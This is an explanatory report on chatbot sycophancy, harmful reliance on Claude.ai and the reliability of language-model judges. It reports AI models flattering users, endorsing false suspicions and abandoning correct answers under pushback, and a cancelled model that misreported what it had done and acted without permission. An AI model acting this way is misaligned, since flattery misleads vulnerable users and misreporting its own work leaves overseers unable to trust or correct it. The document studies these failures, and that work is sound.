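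An automatic classifier can also show where sycophancy is most common. Willison quotes a 2026 analysis in which Anthropic checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, spoke frankly and gave praise in proportion to merit. The analysis found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Few users could have discovered that difference from their own chats.

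### What OpenAI changed, and later launches

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches on the basis of qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase in which users could give direct feedback, and release notes that explain known limitations.

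Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rollback restored a version from late March that was also sycophantic, and Altman acknowledged that the last couple of updates had been too. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

After the less sycophantic GPT-5 came out, some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI made it warmer with touches such as "Good question" and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objected that the company had not explained how praising a user's question differs from sycophancy. One way to tell them apart would be to test whether the model also says "Good question" when the question is bad. Commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and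 linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

A launch in August 2026 shows how OpenAI now handles conflicting evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that update, has no separate section on sycophancy, but it covers emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm in long conversations with simulated users. In the self-harm test, which was deliberately difficult, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages broke the company's policy, compared with 3.3% of the previous model's. OpenAI launched the update anyway because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in online tests, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The online tests are better evidence than the A/B test of 2025 because they counted bad replies and not just what users liked. But conversations about self-harm are rare, so even a large increase could be hard to detect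 in a small online test.

Outside tests of sycophancy give mixed results. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users consider ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, although the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a November study by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers disputed models' correct answers about climate change. All 15 models gave up a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection.

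OpenAI has since cancelled a launch because of a model's behaviour. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. According to OpenAI, its deception evaluations had rarely blocked a launch directly as of early 2025. The cancellation suggests that the company now takes such faults more seriously, but it does not show that a tester's unease alone would be enough to stop a release.

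## Thumbs-up ratings and harmful conversations on Claude.ai

OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update after users complained in public. But a chatbot can also harm people who have no complaint about it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, and compared an automated classifier's findings with users' ratings. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and outsiders cannot examine the conversations.

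### Three kinds of distortion

The researchers call a conversation "disempowering" if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate or moves their judgements or actions away from their own values. They looked for three kinds:

- **Reality distortion:** the user comes to believe something false, for example because Claude agrees that a neighbour is spying on them through the television.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
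- **Action distortion:** the user hands over a personal decision or action, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it.

The researchers judged harm by whether the result of relying on Claude fitted the user's own values. Reliance alone did not count as harm, just as following a doctor's advice does not. Because transcripts rarely show a user's values or what the user did next, the researchers mostly graded the potential for distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. They looked separately for signs that harm had already occurred, such as a user who regretted sending a message.

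### How Clio classified the conversations

The researchers used Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without staff reading them, on a random sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as requests to fix code, which left about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded each one and wrote short descriptions of what had happened. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group for the researchers to read.

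To check Opus 4.5's grades, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, three for the distortions and four for risk factors such as vulnerability and emotional attachment. The model's grade matched the person's in 74% of the 350 comparisons and was within one level in 96%. In a separate check, the first filter wrongly removed about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

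The check of 50 conversations is reasonable evidence that the grades mean something, but weak support for the rate of a rare problem. Opus 4.5 gave a grade of severe potential for reality distortion to 0.076% of the sample, or about 1,140 conversations. If it had wrongly given that grade to 1% of the 110,000 conversations it read, about 1,100 of those cases would be false. A check of 50 cannot rule out that error rate. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. Some conversations were flagged for treating Claude as an authority, one of their risk factors, when the users had actually made Claude call them "Master".

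Anthropic (2026) describes a similar difficulty in a pilot that let outside researchers use the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Results depend on how a researcher words the question that Claude answers about each conversation, and mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. The researchers tested their questions on public chats they could read, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's own traffic.

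### Rates of harm and users' ratings

Severe forms of each distortion appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of them a thumbs-up, which served as the baseline. The table combines results from both samples. Its rates for severe potential come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

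| | Reality | Value judgement | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe potential, share of all conversations | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Signs of actual harm, share of all conversations | 1 in 2,100 | None found | 1 in 5,600 |
| Thumbs-up rate with moderate or severe potential | Above baseline | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Thumbs-up rate with signs of actual harm | Above baseline | Below baseline | Below baseline |

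Users gave a thumbs-up to roughly four in five or more of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. A company that checked only conversations rated thumbs-down would have missed most of them.

The difference in the last row makes sense because someone who sends a partner a message written by Claude may get an angry answer within minutes, then return to the same conversation and complain. Clio's summaries of such cases include phrases like "I should have listened to my own intuition". A person who has adopted a false belief usually gets no such quick sign that something is wrong. If Claude has "confirmed" that relatives are plotting against them, they may feel grateful that someone finally understands. Most users in this group still held their false belief at the end of the conversation, and some had ended relationships or lost money because of it.

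Users had often asked for the kind of response they received. In conversations with potential for reality distortion, Claude more often endorsed a suspicion the user already had than invented a false claim. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling, which neither Claude nor the user could know for certain.

### Reasons to doubt the ratings comparison

Part of the link between risk and approval may come from the grading rules. The classifier's instructions treat pushback from the user as a sign of independent thinking, which lowers the distortion grade. Users who push back are presumably also less likely to give a thumbs-up. Grading Claude's replies with the user's reactions hidden would test the link more fairly.

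The signs of actual harm depend even more on how the user feels. For actions and value judgements, the classifier had to find regret or a similar feeling about Claude's influence. For beliefs, it was enough that the user said they were now convinced of something false. These definitions would tend to select dissatisfied users for actions and value judgements, and satisfied users for beliefs. Someone who sent a damaging message and blamed their partner for the result would not count as harmed. The result for value judgements is also probably based on very few conversations, since the researchers found no actual harm of that kind in the main sample.

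Timing may explain a little more. The monthly thumbs-up rate rose from about 76% to 84% between October 2024 and October 2025, and conversations with potential for distortion became more common over the same period. If these conversations were twice as common from June 2025 onwards as before, and users rated them like other conversations from the same month, their average thumbs-up rate would be 80.7%, almost a point above the baseline for the whole period.

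Rated conversations also differ from ordinary ones. The filter kept 22% of rated conversations and 7% of ordinary ones, so people seem more likely to rate personal conversations than routine ones. A rating covers the whole conversation, so a thumbs-up might be for one useful reply among a hundred. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer.

It is also unclear how much such ratings would distort training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts the replies people would prefer and can serve as a training reward. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, then used the preference model to choose among them. This did not much change how common disempowering replies were. However, the preference model had been trained to favor honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones,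 so it was not a direct copy of users' thumbs ratings.

### Experiments with sycophantic assistants

Experiments can avoid some of these problems because researchers decide which assistant each person uses. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o different instructions to create a sycophantic assistant that affirmed the user's views, a neutral one that took no side, and a challenging one that raised counterarguments. All three had the same instructions on tone.

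In one experiment, 500 US adults described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with each assistant, without knowing which was which. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance (effect size Cohen's *w* = 0.46). Those who did were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose the other assistants to say that theirs gave the most useful advice.

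In a separate trial of longer use, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three assistants or to none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks. The table shows the differences between the sycophantic and neutral groups, measured in standard deviations.

| Outcome after using the sycophantic assistant | Difference from the neutral group |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 0.20 lower |
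| Preference for close friends and family over AI for advice | 0.19 smaller |
| Gap between feeling understood by people and by the AI | 0.25 smaller |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference |

On the 7-point scale, average satisfaction with social interactions was 5.51 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. This is a small effect. If one person were picked at random from each group, the neutral user would be more satisfied about 56% of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to measure satisfaction but classed it as exploratory, so the finding needs replication. They also chose topics where approval could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, and the effect might be smaller in ordinary use. Because the comparison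 group used a neutral assistant, the finding does not show that sycophantic AI is worse than no AI.

Participants' ratings would not have revealed this problem, because after each conversation the sycophantic group found the assistant more helpful and felt better than the neutral group did. Both groups spent as much time with other people, so a record of their social activity would not have revealed it either.

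*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to be objective, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly disputed the model's answers, the objective version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

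Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. After adjustment, users rated the objective version lower than the ordinary one on a 5-point scale, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The sycophantic versions scored no higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one already agreed with users most of the time.

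The researchers measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and the policy questions had no correct answer, so the results do not show that people preferred wrong answers. The researchers also cannot tell whether participants disliked the disagreement or the way the objective version expressed it. If tone was the problem, a company could raise the ratings without making the model less accurate.

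In a separate experiment, 198 people used the same four versions to improve emails they had written. An automatic grader scored the quality of the final drafts, and the scores did not differ significantly between versions. A difference of more than about 0.2 points on the 5-point scale is unlikely, so the objective version does not seem to have helped people much more than the others with this fairly easy task.

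### Whether to override what people say they like

One response to these findings is that ratings measure short-term liking and should count for less when they conflict with other evidence. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people trust mentors and therapists partly because they are willing to say unwelcome things. Training that rewards approval at the end of each reply does little to encourage this in a chatbot. They also cite Luettgau and colleagues, who found that people readily follow personal advice from AI but their wellbeing does not improve.

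The opposite view is that overriding people's stated preferences is paternalistic. An adult who asks for reassurance, or for a message to send, has told the company what they want. If someone who struggles with writing has Claude draft a difficult letter to a sister and sends it unchanged, a classifier might count this as a risk of action distortion, even though the letter may say exactly what the sender meant. As the NIST report noted, Clio cannot establish a user's intent for certain, and values are no easier to infer. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings may reflect a robust desire to defer. They also say that an assistant disempowers users if it replaces their values with its own, even with good intentions. A company that withholds advice for the user's own good could also be replacing the user's values with its own.

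Anderson and colleagues try to avoid paternalism by making the change optional. They want companies to offer at least one mode that aims at long-term wellbeing, while keeping the ordinary assistant for everyone else. Users could choose whether the chatbot should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them. The chatbot would explain why it disagreed, and users could overrule it. This seems a fair compromise, though the people who most need a challenge may be the least likely to choose one. Anderson and colleagues also acknowledge that defaults and labels would still steer people.

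The paternalism objection is much weaker for false beliefs. Someone who asks whether their colleagues are spying on them presumably wants a true answer. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Correcting a false belief can therefore serve the user's preference, even if the user rates it thumbs-down. No comparable fact settles whether someone should forgive a partner, so the user's view deserves more weight there.

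### Asking again later

Anderson and colleagues suggest asking willing users again days or weeks after a conversation, when they may know how the advice turned out. Companies could first use the answers to evaluate their models, and later to train them if the answers proved reliable.

Such a test could help decide between the two views. Suppose a company randomly gives consenting users either an assistant that mostly agrees or one that asks more questions. At first, 85% of the first group and 75% of the second approve. If approval a month later is 65% and 75%, the early ratings were a poor guide to what people want on reflection. If it is still 85% and 75%, the company has much less reason to override the early ratings. Random assignment matters because people who seek advice in a crisis may be unhappy a month later whatever the assistant told them.

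Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose an assistant after only three exchanges with each one. Asking people to choose again after several weeks of use would be more informative, especially if researchers first told half of them about the effect on social satisfaction. If most still wanted the sycophantic assistant, their choice would be an informed one.

Companies could also measure wellbeing directly, using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, as Anderson and colleagues suggest. But work, health and family affect wellbeing far more than a chatbot is likely to, so detecting small effects would require large trials. Detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations with 80% power takes about 390 people in each group, and detecting 0.05 takes about 6,300. In the three-week trial, 84% of people with an assistant completed every session, but the researchers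 paid them. Unpaid users would probably answer less often, and someone whose relationship ended after they took Claude's advice might have stopped using Claude.

Follow-ups also raise privacy concerns, because the company has to link a person's later answers to an earlier conversation, whereas Clio analyzes each conversation separately. Anderson and colleagues would limit follow-ups to people who opt in and collect as little information as possible.

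Delayed ratings are least useful for false beliefs, since a person may be even more convinced a month later. A classifier can check a well-known conspiracy theory against public evidence, but it cannot check claims about someone's private life this way. In one example of severe reality distortion from Sharma and colleagues' instructions, a user thinks her husband is poisoning her, and the AI repeatedly supports her fears without evidence. A classifier can recognise that the AI was too confident, but the transcript contains only the user's side of the story, and asking her again would produce the same account. Finding out whether her belief was false would require evidence from outside the conversation.

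## Language models that stand in for human judges

A company can ask a language model to judge tone, clarity, helpfulness and satisfaction, even though these seem to call for human judgement. The model can grade every conversation a chatbot has in a day, including those that staff may not read, as Clio does. If its grades matched people's, it could replace most surveys, ratings and expert reviews.

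### How a model judge works

A basic model judge is a general-purpose model prompted with the user's question, the chatbot's answer and a rubric that lists the criteria or describes what each score means. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three versions, in which the judge scores a single answer, chooses the better of two, or compares an answer with a reference solution.

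Scoring each answer separately takes fewer judgments when there are many systems to compare, since 20 systems make 190 pairs, but pairwise choices can pick up smaller differences. A reference answer helps when a wrong answer might mislead the judge. On maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when it first wrote its own solution and used that as a reference.

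Developers can also calibrate a judge on human labels. If people usually give a 3 where the judge gives a 4, a program can adjust the scores. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) asks a model several questions about a conversation, including how satisfied it would be as the user, and calibrates the results on human ratings. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) instead showed model judges what people had said about replies to the same prompt. The judges then agreed more with one another and with the researchers' own careful labels, but this method needs human labels for every prompt.

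Zheng and colleagues' study did much to win acceptance for using language models as judges. They wrote 80 two-part questions, had six models answer them, and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to pick the better answers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person on 85% of comparisons, while two people agreed on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. When people who had disagreed with GPT-4 saw its judgement, they found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

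### Agreement beyond chance

Raw percentages like these are hard to interpret, because two raters who paid no attention would still agree quite often. Suppose a person and a model judge each approve 70% of a chatbot's answers and agree on 80% of them. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would approve 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the answers and both would reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would agree on 58% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

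kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one label is rare. If a person rejects 5% of answers as unsafe and a model judge approves everything, they agree on 95% of answers, but kappa is 0. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem, in which judges mostly gave the same label, such as "safe", which made their agreement look more reliable than it was.

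Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models for *Reliability without Validity*. On Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench data, a raw agreement of 85% corresponded to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only about 0.48. Chance can explain only part of this gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. If the three verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be 33%, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Their 85% leaves out the comparisons that people called ties, but their kappa seems to include them. When ties are included, Zheng and colleagues' figure is 66% agreement, which gives a kappa of 0.49 on the same assumption about chance. The 63% agreement between two people gives 0.45. A good model judge therefore seems to predict a person's preference about as well as another person would,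 which is a modest standard because people's preferences differ so much.

Language models judge better when there is a right answer. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.49 on MT-Bench but 0.88 on JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness. A judge's rank on one benchmark does not reliably predict its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 models on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, so a company has to test a judge on the company's own task.

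### Expert and subjective tasks

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews ten studies that compared LLM judges with human experts and finds kappas from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. Such figures can hide large differences in agreement between criteria. The table below draws on four studies. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used LLM judges to grade scientific work by models, and *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) used one to decide whether replies broke given rules. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) used a majority vote of three models to grade replies to users showing signs of psychosis. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) covers an assistant that answers students' questions about policies.

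| What the judge had to decide | Kappa with people |
|---|---|
| Whether a reply to a user showing psychosis lacked a referral | 0.97 |
| Whether a model's scientific work was valid | 0.82 |
| Whether a reply broke a given rule | 0.71 |
| How well the retrieved text supported the policy assistant's answer | 0.40 |
| Whether a reply to a user showing psychosis "embellishes" | 0.34 |
| How correct the policy assistant's answer was | 0.14 |

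The best of these judges come close to human consistency, though kappas from different tasks are only roughly comparable because they depend on how common each label is. Two people had a kappa of 0.76 on whether a reply broke a rule, and between 0.82 and 0.91 on whether the scientific work was valid.

Deciding whether a text "embellishes" takes more interpretation than spotting a missing referral. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Its judge agreed well with people on whether a reply refused a request or pointed to outside help. But on a five-point scale for psychological grounding, the judge's scores were on average 0.56 points above one human rater's and 0.94 above another's.

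The very low kappa for correctness probably has a different cause. The judge, GPT-5.4, received the passages that the policy assistant had retrieved. If the assistant had retrieved the wrong policy, its answer could match the passage and still be wrong, and the judge might not have had the data to detect the error.

### Whose judgement the model predicts

Researchers often compare a model judge with the average or median of several people's ratings. This can overstate how well the judge agrees with people, because a median varies less than any one person's rating. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on software tasks using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can handle several raters and ordered scales.

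In one dataset, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. The model Mistral Large's agreement with the students' median rating was 0.28, higher than the students' agreement with one another, which was 0.23. When the researchers instead compared each student with the median of the other eight, agreement was 0.40. The difference between 0.28 and 0.40 was not statistically significant, but this comparison gives no evidence that the model did better than the students.

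Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored significantly below this kind of human baseline in all nine comparisons that used a full set of items, and did not consistently improve on the older judges. These scores may somewhat understate how well the models can judge, because the researchers reused prompts from the original studies. A judge that is always one point stricter than people also gets a lower alpha, though calibration could correct that difference. On readability, two methods that combined several judgements from a smaller model did about as well as the human baseline.

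A harder problem is that an average rating may not match the view of any group of people. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) give the example of a Reddit comment about laws on women's bodies, which four men and four women rated on a scale from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive).

| | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2.5 |
| Women | 1, 1, 3, 5 | 2.5 |

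A language model that rates the comment 2.5 matches both the men's and the women's average, but its score doesn't show that one of the women found the comment very offensive. Eight people are too few to establish how men and women differ in general.

Occhipinti and colleagues compared 23 openly available models with 43,402 human ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. The models matched white and college-educated raters best, and matched men and women about equally well. Among models trained to follow instructions, the average gap in fit between white and Black raters was 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one point on the five-point scale. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group tended to bring it closer to majority groups and further from minority groups, especially on offensiveness.

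Testing a model judge against pooled human ratings may not reveal that it misses a minority's views. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a way to decide whether a model can replace human raters, includes a simulation in which a larger and a smaller group of raters hold different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did. A company that wants to know whether a reply offends a minority of its users has to compare the model's judgments with that minority's ratings separately.

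### Order, length, tone and a model's own style

Researchers test language model judges for bias by changing something that should not affect the verdict. Zheng and colleagues gave the models two similar answers and then swapped their order. GPT-4's verdict stayed the same in 65% of cases and Claude-v1's in 24%. They also padded answers by adding a reworded copy of a list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 chose the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 chose it 9% of the time.

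Judges have improved since then, though unevenly. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) counted how many more verdicts changed when they altered a prompt than when they sent the same prompt again. Swapping the answers changed 37 and 21 more verdicts per 100 for two older judges, but at most 6 more for any of five judges from 2026. But the newer judges tended to score padded answers lower, so padding could make a good answer lose.

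Other studies disagree about the effect of length. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favoured the longer answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one. The difference in method probably explains much of the conflict.

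A judge can also be consistent but biased. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 when it judged the same pairs again, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Showing the judge each pair in both orders would expose this bias, which repeating the question in the same order would miss. Counting a changed verdict as a tie would then limit the harm.

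Evidence that models favour their own style is weaker. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 25% higher, but they considered their data too limited to determine whether the models favoured themselves. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that a real difference in quality can look like favouritism in a simple comparison. *Judging the Judges* found that models varied in which model families they preferred and did not always favour their own.

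Emotional tone and citations influenced the 2026 judges about as much as the older ones. Some of these reactions may be reasonable, because the citations were invented and rewriting an answer in an angry or fearful tone may also have made it less clear. Lukassen and colleagues tested only pairs with a known better answer, and they warn that their results may not apply to questions such as whether a lay reader would find an explanation helpful. If readers dislike an angry explanation, a judge that marks it down is predicting their view correctly, so researchers would have to ask readers before calling the judge's reaction a bias.

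### Satisfaction inferred from what users write

A company can also use a model to estimate users' satisfaction from what they write. This provides more data than thumbs ratings, which only 1% to 3% of users leave, according to research cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026). *BoRP* (2026) uses a five-point scale that runs from insults to strong praise. A follow-up question that builds on the answer counts as a 4, which is a sensible guess, but people also ask follow-up questions because an answer was incomplete. Someone who gets what they need may also leave without writing anything more.

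Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, used a language model to detect positive or negative feeling in about 36,000 turns from 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant. The model found such feeling in about 8% of turns, while the developers had left thumbs ratings on 0.6%. About seven in eight of the turns where the model found feeling were negative, perhaps because users have to describe a problem to get it fixed but gain nothing by praising a good answer.

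The model's labels matched those of two researchers in 75% of a sample. This shows that the model could identify the feeling in a message, but it doesn't establish that the labels reflected whether the user was satisfied. Only 32 turns had both a clear label from the model and a thumbs rating from the user. Nam and colleagues report a significant association between these labels and ratings. Their statistics imply a correlation of about 0.5, but 32 turns are too few to estimate it precisely.

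*WildFeedback* (2024) shows why accuracy is a poor measure of how well a language model detects user satisfaction. GPT-4 identified signs of satisfaction with 91.7% accuracy, measured against labels from hired annotators, not from the users themselves. But only about 73% of the signs it reported matched the annotators' labels, and it found only about 73% of the signs they had labeled. These figures imply that about 15% of the cases contained such a sign, so a program that never reported one would have been about 85% accurate.

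*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges' scores with those of 90 users, who rated an assistant's replies one by one while planning things such as trips and meals. Over 6,474 replies, ordinary model judges' scores correlated only weakly with the users' own, at 0.13 to 0.21. A judge that also received a summary of the user's earlier ratings and preferences reached 0.36, but a much simpler method that reused the user's rating of a similar earlier reply reached 0.33. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from knowing how generous each user was. The judge given the summary was clearly better at spotting dissatisfied users, though still far from reliable.

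Language model judges can appear to agree with people much more closely when scores are averaged. In *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2024), judges' average scores for each kind of request had a correlation of 0.95 with the satisfaction that 420 people reported with it. A company could use such a judge to learn whether its chatbot handles requests for facts better than requests for advice, but this result is not evidence that the judge can identify which users were unhappy.

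What users say also depends on how they are asked. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the ratings people gave a chatbot and the feelings a model detected in their interview answers about it. The model may have misread some answers, but a person can also give a 4 out of 5 to be polite and then spend several minutes describing problems.

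### Correcting many scores with a few labels

A biased judge can still be useful if people check some of its work. Suppose a judge approves 82% of 10,000 outputs. People label a random sample of 200 and approve 71%, while the judge approves 80% of the same 200. The judge is too generous by 9 points on the sample, so the company subtracts that from the full result:

corrected estimate = 0.82 − (0.80 − 0.71) = 0.73

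Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces it to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. The estimate is slightly higher than the 0.71 from people alone because the judge's scores suggest the sample was a little worse than the rest.

The judge helps less the more often it disagrees with people. Two hundred human labels alone give a margin of error of about 6.3 points. If the judge and the people disagree on 15% of the outputs, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 5.3 points, which would take about 285 human labels to match without the judge. If they disagree on 30%, the margin grows to about 7.5 points, and the company would do better to use the human labels alone. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a later version of the method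 that avoids this problem by giving the judge less weight when it adds little. The paper's software requires at least 15 labelled items because the method can perform badly with very few.

The correction works only if the labelled sample represents the rest. If the company labels only conversations that users complained about, it learns how much the judge overrates those conversations, which may be very different from the judge's error on ordinary ones. Most versions of the method also assume that earlier labels do not influence which outputs people label next, although newer versions relax this assumption.

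Even with a random sample, the correction fixes only the average. If the judge is too generous by 18 points for half the users and accurate for the other half, subtracting 9 points corrects the overall figure but leaves each group's figure off by 9 points. To compare groups, the company needs enough labels from each. Even then, it cannot tell which individual scores are wrong.

### Cost, consistency and change

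The case for model judges is strongest for large, repetitive jobs. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, 1,000 judgements cost between $0.31 and $7.28 with the 2026 language models. Paying a person $20 an hour to make the same judgements, at two minutes each, would cost about $670. Models that return only a probability for each option were cheaper still, at 2 to 20 cents per 1,000 judgements, but all eight they tested were sensitive to the order of the answers.

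Human raters also get tired and apply standards unevenly, and METR's maintainers rejected some human-written patches that their own projects had already merged. The 2026 judges gave the same verdict 91% to 98% of the time when given the same prompt again. A company comparing two versions of a chatbot therefore has good reason to grade both with the same judge, because a bias that affected both versions equally would largely cancel out.

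A model judge's consistency becomes a weakness when people's judgements change. After OpenAI made ChatGPT less sycophantic, some users complained that it had become cold. A judge calibrated on earlier complaints about flattery might have scored the colder replies as an improvement. The same can happen when a software project adopts new conventions or a chatbot gains features that the original raters never saw. The judge may also change. Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes update hosted models unannounced. Keeping a fixed copy of an open model prevents this, but does not keep its scores in line with people's current opinions.

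A judge can become outdated without any change in its own scores. Suppose it approves 82% of replies every month while the share that people would approve falls from 73% to 62%. If people labelled a new random sample of 200 replies each month, the correction to the judge's approval rate would grow from about 9 points to about 20, and the company would probably notice. Detecting a fall of only 3 points would take about 2,500 labels a month, assuming the judge and people still disagreed on about 15% of replies.

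Fresh labels are especially important when a company trains a model on a judge's scores, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. People have to label replies from the newly trained model, because replies from before the training would not yet show the bad habits that the judge rewarded.
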